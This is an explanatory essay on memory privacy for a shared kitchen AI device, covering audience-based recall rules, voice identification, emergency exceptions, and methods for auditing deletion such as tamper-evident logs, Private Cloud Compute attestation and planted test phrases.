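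The rule doesn't guarantee that an assistant will find what people are entitled to hear, so the recall results are more informative. With the audience rule, the top five results contained 97.2% of the relevant permitted evidence on average, compared with 67.4% for unrestricted retrieval and 74.0% for separate memories for each conversation. Unrestricted retrieval scored lower because facts about other people took up places in the top five. On one type of question, its score fell from 97.4% with none of these facts to 61.6% with eight, while the audience rule's score stayed at 97.4%.

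The simpler method of retrieving the 20 most relevant items and then removing the forbidden ones did equally well. However, eight distractors could never fill all 20 places, while a household's notes might contain hundreds, enough to fill them.

Liu also predicted that the rule would stop the assistant from answering with a fact about the wrong person. In nearly 10,000 answers from each store, this error occurred 7 times with unrestricted retrieval and never with the rule. The statistical test Liu chose in advance was too weak to confirm a difference below about 17 in 10,000, so the experiment didn't establish the joint hypothesis, which combined this prediction with those about recall. That result isn't evidence against the rule, and an unplanned test did favor it.

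Liu also added the rule to an existing assistant. AI reviewers marked 195 of its 210 answers correct. In the other 15, the assistant wrongly declined to answer. These failures came from three scenarios, which involved an approved widening, an intersection and overlapping audiences. They are some of the cases where the rule differs from simply keeping everyone's memories separate.

Existing benchmarks provide little independent evidence that the rule withholds the right items. Liu tried to use *GATEMEM*, but none of its checkpoints specifies an audience. On 2,549 questions from three other datasets, every method found the same evidence, because those datasets contain nothing meant for a different audience.

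### The owner upstairs

Liu's assistant works like an executive assistant, joining emails and chats on its owner's behalf. The papers therefore include the owner in every audience and count the owner as present in every turn. This makes sense when the owner is a party to the conversations. But Dana, who owns the device, was upstairs when Chloe told Ben her news, and the device would still label the remark {Dana, Ben, Chloe}. If Dana asked about it that evening, the rule would allow the device to repeat everything.

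Liu's papers don't examine a version without this owner privilege. This analysis assumes that an audience contains only the people who were present, and that Dana counts as present only when Dana can see or hear the reply.

The device has to drop both assumptions. If it removed Dana from the audience but still counted Dana as present in every turn, even Ben couldn't recall the remark. If it stopped counting Dana as present but left Dana in the audience, Dana could still recall it.

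| Who is present | May the device use Chloe's remark under Liu's rule? | And without owner privilege? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | No |
| Ben | Yes | Yes |
| Ben and Chloe | Yes | Yes |
| Ben and Dana | Yes | No |
| Ben and Eli | No | No |
| Ben and an unrecognized person | No | No |

The proofs about smaller gatherings and newcomers still work, because neither depends on the owner. But there are two new problems. One is that a summary combining a conversation between Ben and Chloe with one between Dana and Eli has an empty audience, so nobody can ever use it. In Liu's version, the owner still could.

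The other problem arises when the room is empty. The empty set is a subset of every audience, so if the device runs a task overnight with nobody present, the formula lets it use everything it has stored. A morning message the task produces for Dana could then include Chloe's news. The device should count whoever will receive the result as present, and use only public items if it doesn't know who that is.

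Someone other than Dana would also have to approve grants. *Remini* (2025), a study of a chatbot that helps loved ones reminisce together, draws on Communication Privacy Management theory, in which people who share private information become its co-owners and have to negotiate who else may know. By this standard, the news belongs to Chloe and Ben. Letting Ben approve a grant alone would match ordinary life, since he can already tell Dana himself and take responsibility for it. Requiring Chloe's approval as well would protect her better.

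Families don't seem to have a settled view of whom a shared device should serve. Luria, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Social Boundaries for Personal Agents in the Interpersonal Space of the Home*, showed storyboards to 54 people from 18 families. One child thought a personal agent should be loyal to its user, but added, "If it's your family's, I don't know." A few participants expected priority over a device in their own bedroom but not over one in a shared room. That distinction gives some support for removing Dana's privilege in the kitchen.

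Changing the formula would achieve little if Dana could open the transcripts in the device's app. The app would need to apply the same rule, and Dana's account couldn't hold the keys to Ben and Chloe's conversation. It might also be hard to sell a device that withholds some conversations from its buyer.

### Working out who is in the room

Liu's system identifies people by their email addresses, chat accounts and phone numbers, but a kitchen device has to recognize voices or faces. In *HyVox*, Addy, Calle Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested a low-power voice recognition system on 20 simulated households. When the system was set to accept strangers at the same rate as it rejected enrolled members, that rate was 5.5% with two members and 13.2% with 20. The best conventional system they tested had error rates of 0.6% and 2.4% but used 7.6 times as much energy.

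The system should reject a stranger only if they sound unlike every enrolled person, so rejecting strangers gets harder as more people enroll. When Addy and colleagues kept the setting that suited a household of two, the system accepted 32.1% of strangers in a household of 20. If Dana enrolls every regular guest so that they can recall their own conversations, the next stranger is more likely to pass as one of them. These tests used clear recordings of people reading aloud, so the same systems would probably do worse in a noisy kitchen.

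Voice recognition also misses anyone who stays silent. The consequences depend on when this happens:

- If the device misses someone while recording, that person only loses access to the conversation later.
- If it misses someone while answering, that person may hear a secret.

Wrongly adding someone to the audience during recording gives that person lasting access to what was said, while the same mistake during an answer only makes the device withhold too much. The device should therefore need strong evidence to count someone as part of the original audience, but when answering, it should treat even a footstep as a sign that somebody else may be listening.

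Liu measured the cost of caution in a small set of cases with missing, conflicting, forged or otherwise faulty identity evidence:

| What the system does | Forbidden items exposed | Permitted items lost |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as if nothing were wrong | 11 of 13 | 1 of 43 |
| Uses only public items | 0 of 13 | 15 of 43 |
| Quarantines items until it settles who is who | 0 of 13 | 27 of 43 |
| Gives items only to the owner until then | 0 of 13 | 11 of 43 |

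Of the three cautious policies, giving items only to the owner loses the least, but in the kitchen case it would give Chloe's news to Dana. None of the three helps if the device makes a mistake with high confidence.

Google's smart speakers already apply a simpler check. According to Google's *Allow personal results on your speakers & displays*, when Voice Match is on, the assistant gives a user's personal results only to a voice it recognizes as that user's. If someone turns Voice Match off and personal results back on, anyone can get them. The voice check also doesn't establish who else is listening, and anyone near a smart display can see the calendar events on it.

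Recognition also reduces privacy. According to Google's *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*, each voice profile needs a Google account, and the home keeps a person's voice pattern even if they turn recognition off on one of its devices. To gain the right to recall her own conversations, Chloe would have to give Dana's household a lasting way to recognize her.

The device could reduce this drawback by enrolling only residents. It would store Chloe's remark with the audience {Ben} and keep no voiceprint of her. This is safe as long as it has recognized Ben correctly, because listing fewer people than were present can't give access to anyone who wasn't there. Ben could recall the appointment when he is alone, but Chloe couldn't. Liu's version wouldn't store the remark if it couldn't identify her. That would protect her from theft and court orders as well, but Ben would lose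 the appointment date.

Neither version asks Chloe's permission to listen. *Who Remembers What?* (2026), which tests memory shared among users, warns that low leakage in its tests doesn't justify deploying such a system without access control and a privacy review. It also calls for consent before sharing and a way for people to inspect and delete what the system learned from them.

### Absent people and emergencies

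The audience rule depends on who heard a remark, not whom it is about. If Ben tells Dana the next evening about Chloe's treatment, the new record has the audience {Ben, Dana}, so Chloe can't recall it and has no say over it. Liu implements only the part of contextual integrity that concerns recipients, so the rule also lets the device mention the treatment to Ben and Chloe during a birthday toast.

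The audience rule handles some delicate situations well. Luria and colleagues found that families expected an agent not to mention a surprise party in front of the child it was for. Under the rule, the agent would stay silent without anyone marking the party as a secret, provided the child hadn't overheard the planning.

Giving absent people control is harder. The device could let Chloe restrict any record about her, but it would first have to work out that "she's starting it in March" refers to Chloe. Telling her the record exists would also reveal that Ben had discussed her with Dana.

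Emergencies are a more serious problem. Suppose Chloe collapses in the kitchen while Ben is out, and a paramedic asks what medicine she takes. Without owner privilege, the device can't tell Dana. Under Liu's original rule it can, but only if Dana leaves the paramedic and asks in another room. A grant made in advance wouldn't help, because grants can name only people the system can identify.

Almost all participants in the study by Luria and colleagues wanted an exception for emergencies, in which the agent would alert the parents, but they disagreed about what counts as an emergency. One parent wanted to hear only about threats to life, while another wanted to know about even "an orange flag". If a language model decides, the rule again depends on the model's judgment. Chloe could instead make a short medical note public, but few guests would think to do this. It seems better to let a person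 trigger the exception, for medical facts only, with a log entry that Chloe can see afterwards.

*Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) suggests that an agent should ask family members for permission before it shares safety-related information about them. This might work for a teenager who seems increasingly withdrawn, but not for someone who is unconscious.

### Sharing by role

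Companies often control access by job rather than by who attended a conversation. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to groups of AI agents. Administrators specify which agents each user may use and which resources, such as databases, each agent may use. An agent can use a stored item to answer a user only if the user may currently use every agent that helped create the item and the answering agent may currently use every resource the item came from. Each user also has a private memory.

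In one test, five users asked questions about 609 news articles. When half of their questions overlapped, shared memory cut calls to outside resources by 61% compared with separate memories. Another test had four business roles, and only the strategy director could use every agent. These tests show that sharing memory saves work, but they provide little evidence about whether the system can keep household secrets. The system also relies on language models to redact what it stores, and Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that it may occasionally breach its policies.

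In Dana's home, Dana and Ben would both have permission to use the kitchen agent. If the system put Chloe's remark in shared memory, Dana could retrieve it, because the permissions don't depend on who was in the room. An administrator could send all conversations to private memory instead, but then Dana and Ben couldn't both recall a conversation they had together.

Roles work better than the audience rule when somebody needs information from a conversation they missed. A new babysitter should know about a child's allergy even if the parents discussed it months ago. A role could give the babysitter access on the first day, while the audience rule would require a grant. Families also think in roles to some extent. Participants in the study by Luria and colleagues generally wanted parents to have more access than children, and residents more than guests. But older teenagers were more likely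 to want the same access as their parents, and some parents admitted that they would look at their children's information even though they thought they shouldn't.

A household device could control access by role for facts that people deliberately enter for others, such as allergies and emergency contacts, and by audience for everything it overhears. The babysitter would then get the allergy list but not the argument in which the parents first mentioned the allergies.

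## How a memory policy can be audited

Nobody in Dana's kitchen can see whether the device applies an audience rule or deletes what it should, so they have to rely on what the company tells them. An auditor can check a company's statement only if some observation would prove it false. A promise such as "we delete what is not needed" is little help, because the company decides what it needs.

A short policy for the kitchen device could make one such statement for each storage layer and requester:

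| Layer or requester | Promise | What would prove a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The device overwrites it within 60 seconds and never saves it to a file | A sound file, or older sound in the buffer |
| Transcript | The device deletes it within 24 hours | A line of it in any file, log or index the next evening |
| Notes and summaries | They expire after 7 days unless someone who was present saves them, and go within an hour if such a person asks | The note, or anything derived from it, after the deadline |
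| Backups | Nobody can read a deleted note in them after 30 days | A restored backup that yields the note on day 31 |
| Model training | The company never trains on the household's conversations | One of the conversations in a training set |
| People in the room | The model receives a note only if everyone who will hear the answer was there | A note in the model's context while an outsider is listening |
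| Company staff | They can't read notes | A staff account or key that opens one |
| Courts | The company tells the household about an order within a week, unless the law forbids it | An order that the company could have disclosed but didn't |

Dana may find seven days too short and Chloe too long, but an auditor can tell whether the company kept to it. The company takes a bigger legal risk with this policy than with the vague promise, because the FTC can treat a specific promise as deceptive if the company breaks it. That may be one reason vague promises are so common.

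### A strict definition of deletion

The word "deletes" needs a definition too. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, compare two versions of events. In the first, Chloe speaks, the company stores her remark, and she later has it deleted. In the second, she never speaks. The company has deleted the remark properly if nobody can tell afterwards which version happened, even with access to the company's whole memory and everything it has sent to other people. In symbols,

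|Pr[*D*(*S*₁, *V*₁) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*S*₂, *V*₂) = 1]| ≤ *ε*

*S* is the state of the company's memory, *V* is what everyone else has seen, and the subscripts mark the two versions. *D* is any test for whether Chloe spoke, with an output of 1 meaning yes, and *ε* is a negligibly small number.

This standard is hard to meet. If a system stores files one after another, a gap can reveal that something was there and how long it was. The company also has to remove whatever depended on the remark, and it can't have shown the remark to anyone else, because deleting it later doesn't change what they saw. A weaker version of the definition lets the company share data with recipients who reliably delete it on request. That could include a storage supplier, but not Dana, because she can't delete Chloe's news from her memory.

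The kitchen example also violates the definition's assumption that the deleted information reaches the company only through the person who wants it deleted. Ben heard Chloe's news too and may mention it to the device himself.

Garg and colleagues assume an honest company that wants to know whether its own procedures work. They offer no way to convince anyone else, which they say is impossible in general because a dishonest company can always keep a secret copy. The same problem arises when a company claims to have retrained a model without someone's data. An audit can catch mistakes and make lying harder, but it can't rule out a secret copy.

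### Provenance and context records

To remove everything that depended on Chloe's remark, the company needs provenance records, which link each note or summary to its sources. Liu's system, which applies the audience rule, keeps these links. It also saves the exact text it is about to send to the model and records why it admitted each item.

An auditor can use the snapshots to check a recall rule directly. If Chloe's remark is in the context while a neighbor is in the room, the device has broken the rule, even if the model's reply happens to leave the remark out. The snapshots are therefore better evidence than the reply.

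A snapshot covers only what passes through the point where the software takes it. If an add-on reads the database and passes text to the model by another route, the snapshot will miss it, so Liu also checked every path from memory to the model. A snapshot can't show whether the device identified people correctly either, because if the device mistook the neighbor for Ben, its records would show no error.

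Provenance records have a similar gap, since an auditor sees only the links that the software recorded. Neither kind of record shows data that is still stored but unused.

### Logs that reveal tampering

The auditor also needs to know that nobody has edited the records. A common method uses hashes, which are short codes calculated from data. If each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, changing an old entry creates a mismatch with the hash stored in the next one. The company can periodically publish a signed copy of the latest hash, so that it can't later change an old entry and recalculate all the hashes after it without being detected.

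Saidi (2026), in *MutMem*, applies this method to an AI agent's memory. The system retrieves a memory more or less often depending on how useful it has been. It adds up the past outcomes (+1 for a good one, −1 for a bad one), squeezes the total into a number *j* between −1 and 1, and updates the memory's weight:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) × *e*^(0.2*j*)

The weight always stays between 0.1 and 3. The system signs each change, and the signature covers the memory's identifier and both weights. Every recall also produces a signed receipt showing what the system returned and in what order.

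The verification program detected the changes Saidi made to weights, signatures and links in a test database. Recording a signed change took about five milliseconds. The signatures show that an authorized program made a change, but not that the memory is true. Someone who steals the signing key can sign any change, and someone who replaces both the database and the auditor's reference copies can make a forgery look consistent.

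MutMem's retention rule would suit the kitchen device badly because it forbids ordinary deletion. If Chloe's remark started with a weight of 1, twelve bad outcomes and no good ones would lower the weight to 0.1, where it would stay. The only way to remove the remark would be to erase the household's entire memory. Saidi keeps everything partly so that investigators can trace attackers who plant false memories. That is a decent reason to keep a company's records but a poor one to keep a guest's medical news. The kitchen device could instead use the signed log to record deletions.

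### Destroying the key

The company can destroy a deleted note's encryption key, as in the tests by Ameur and colleagues, so that it doesn't have to search every backup for the note. An auditor can check this by restoring a backup from before the deletion and trying to decrypt the note with every key the company still has.

If none of them works, the auditor has good evidence that the copies encrypted under that key can't be read. But companies back up keys too, and a forgotten backup would undo the deletion. A chip that creates keys and never releases them makes this less likely.

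The check also doesn't cover text that was copied out of the encrypted note earlier, for example into an export, an error log or a summary with its own key. By the strict definition, even an unreadable file is a trace, because it shows that the company stored something and roughly how much.

### What outsiders can check in Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attested software in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the servers that write Siri Recap's summaries. Before Ben's iPhone sends anything, the server must provide an attestation, a signed statement from its hardware that identifies the software it is running. The phone checks that this software appears in a public log of approved releases, then encrypts the request so that only an approved server can read it. Apple can't remove a release from the log without detection.

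According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, outsiders can download the server software and run it on a Mac with demonstration models. They can also read the source code of some parts, including the filter that limits what a server may write to outside logs. Apple pays up to $1 million for serious flaws. But Apple can take up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, so a server could handle Ben's recaps for weeks before outsiders could examine its software.

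In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software that connects iPhones and Macs to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers. They confirmed that it uses Apple's published protocol. They also sent the servers many test questions and found that the answers didn't depend on earlier requests. This is some evidence against storage, but a server that saved every request without using it in later answers would produce the same results.

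They also found several problems. Outsiders can't rebuild the programs from the source code to confirm that the two match. The servers accepted access tokens two to five times, though each was supposed to work only once, and skipped a signature check in the published code. These two faults affect who may use the service, not whether it stores conversations, but they show that reading the source code isn't enough to know how the servers behave.

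Another researcher, Drinor Selmanaj, found a more serious flaw and received $150,000 for it. Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes* explains that an attacker could write files to a server as it started up and redirect its usage data. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the attacker first needed privileged access to the network, and Apple has fixed the flaw. ThreatCluster reports that the length and timing of requests and answers leaked, but not their text. Selmanaj used Apple's research environment, so the finding supports opening the system to inspection.

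A more basic limit of attestation is that a program can pass the checks and still keep data. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built a small simulation of PCC with two photo-processing programs, both on the approved list. One kept nothing. The other returned identical pictures but also kept about 48 kilobytes of data, from which the researchers could reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photo almost perfectly. The phone's checks accepted both programs for all 27 test photos.

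This isn't evidence that Apple keeps anything. On the real system, researchers could find the extra code by examining the published program. But someone has to examine it, because attestation identifies a program without showing what it does with the data.

PCC has also become harder to assess. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some requests would run on Google's servers, with chips from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Apple promised researchers the same access, but said the protections would arrive gradually over the summer. Its support document for Siri Recap doesn't specify which servers write the recaps.

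### Why this doesn't verify the recap or the watch

If Ben's recap wrongly lists "taking clients" among the key points, attestation can show which software produced those words, but not whether Chloe said them. To measure accuracy, somebody would have to record test conversations and compare them with the recaps.

PCC's checks also don't cover the watch, because they start only when text reaches a server. By then, the watch has started listening, and the phone has transcribed the sound, condensed the transcript and, according to Apple, deleted both. A server that passed every check would still have summarized the café customers whom Cox's watch overheard. After the server has finished, the recap is on Ben's phone, where Apple's seven-day limit depends on his settings.

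Apple (2026) published a report by an outside auditor, who found that Apple's controls for setting up and certifying its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. The audit did not cover Apple's devices or the accuracy of the answers. Under a notice at the front, the general public may read the report but not rely on it.

### Planting phrases

An auditor can also test the finished device from the outside:

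1. Volunteers invent distinctive, harmless facts ("Marlow's ferret is allergic to saffron") and mention them during ordinary conversation in the kitchen.
2. The auditor checks that the device can recall each one, because a fact that it never stored can't test deletion.
3. The volunteers ask the device to delete 60 of the facts. They leave some others alone, to show later that the search still works.
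4. After the deadline, the auditor looks for all of them by asking the device in several ways and by searching every file, log and backup within reach.

If each deletion has an independent 5% chance of failing, a test with 60 phrases has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one failure, because the probability that all 60 deletions succeed is 0.95^60, or about 0.05. If only 1% of deletions fail, all 60 phrases will disappear about 55% of the time, and the auditor would need about 300 phrases to have a 95% chance of catching a failure.

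This calculation assumes that the auditor finds every phrase that survives. If the auditor finds only half of them, the chance of catching a failure with 60 phrases drops from 95% to 78%. The auditor is most likely to miss paraphrases, such as a summary that mentions only that a friend's pet has a food allergy.

It matters even more that the phrases are independent of each other. Suppose deletion fails on 5% of evenings because the nightly summary already includes everything said that evening. If all 60 phrases came from one evening, they would all survive or all be deleted, and the test would catch the fault only 5% of the time. The volunteers should spread the phrases over 60 evenings, or at least over many evenings, rooms and speakers.

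The test can't detect a backup that the auditor never queries, a copy at a supplier or a file on an employee's laptop. A test through the Alexa app, for example, would have missed the transcripts that Amazon kept after users deleted their recordings. The test also can't show that the company left a phrase out of a training set. A company might also recognize the auditor's account and handle its data more carefully than other users' data. Auditors can reduce that risk by buying the device in a shop and using an ordinary account.

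### The log as another record of the conversation

These checks work better with detailed logs, but a detailed log is another record of who said what. If the company deletes Chloe's remark but keeps a snapshot of the prompt that contained it, the company still has the remark. The strict definition of deletion doesn't allow the company to keep a record that it deleted something. Garg and colleagues suggest a variant that does, as long as the company can't tell what the data was. An auditable device needs something like this variant.

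Designers can choose how much each log entry contains:

| What the log keeps | What an auditor can check | What a thief or a court could learn |
|---|---|---|
| The full text sent to the model | Exactly what the model read | Everything in those prompts |
| A random number for each item, with times and the people present | Whether deletions were on time and who was entitled to hear the item | Who was in the kitchen, and when |
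| A digest (a hash of the text) | Whether a particular text matches the entry | Any remark that is easy to guess |
| A digest made with a secret key, which the company destroys on deletion | The same, but only until the deletion | That the device stored something |
| Totals only | Whether the numbers add up | Roughly how much the household talks |

Anyone can test a guess against a plain digest by hashing the guess and comparing the results, even though the digest can't be turned back into text. If the device writes its notes in a standard form, such as "Chloe starts treatment in March", her employer could test all 12 months instantly. Digests of names have the same weakness. Liu's later system identifies audiences by digests, and a household with ten regular visitors has only 1,023 possible groups of them to try.

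A secret key prevents this guessing, and once the key is destroyed, almost no one can use the entry, including the auditor. Saidi makes a similar choice for MutMem's full purge, whose receipt keeps counts and categories but no hashes of the deleted memories. MutMem's ordinary recall receipts reveal more, because they record who asked and which memories came back. In Dana's kitchen, such a receipt could show Chloe's friends that Dana had been asking about her.

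PCC avoids much of the problem because its public log lists software releases, not requests, so the log contains nothing about Chloe. However, Selmanaj's flaw exposed operating data, including the length and timing of requests, which could help someone single out a user even without the text of the requests.

For the kitchen device, the best compromise seems to be a log of random item numbers and keyed digests, kept for a limited time. The company could save full snapshots only during tests, when the people being recorded are volunteers.

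### Who could audit, and who has to

In the EU, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it follows the GDPR's principles, including storage limitation, and regulators can audit it. Goldsteen, Douek and colleagues (2019), in *Forgotten @ Scale*, took this to mean that a company must track every place it stores someone's data and be able to prove that it deleted all of it. Regulators enforce the right to erasure, issuing one penalty every nine days according to Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) in *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*. But the GDPR doesn't require planted phrases, published software or a public log. And if the data never leaves Dana's device, there may be no controller accountable to Chloe.

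No general federal law in the United States requires a company to let outsiders check whether it has deleted data. The FTC can investigate once it suspects a company has broken a promise, as it did with Alexa, but by then the company may have kept the data for years.

Most current checks are voluntary. Apple chose to open Private Cloud Compute to researchers and could narrow their access. Google hired NCC Group to review parts of its similar service, Private AI Compute, including the transparency log and the safeguards against private data escaping after a crash (NCC Group, 2025). Google calls outside validation a first step and plans to allow deeper independent checks later.

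A consumer group could, without permission, buy ten kitchen devices, say test phrases near them for two months and publish which phrases the devices later repeated. This test would show what the household can still recall and whether the device repeats things to the wrong people. To check the backups, the training data and what staff can open, the group would need the company's cooperation or a regulator's help.
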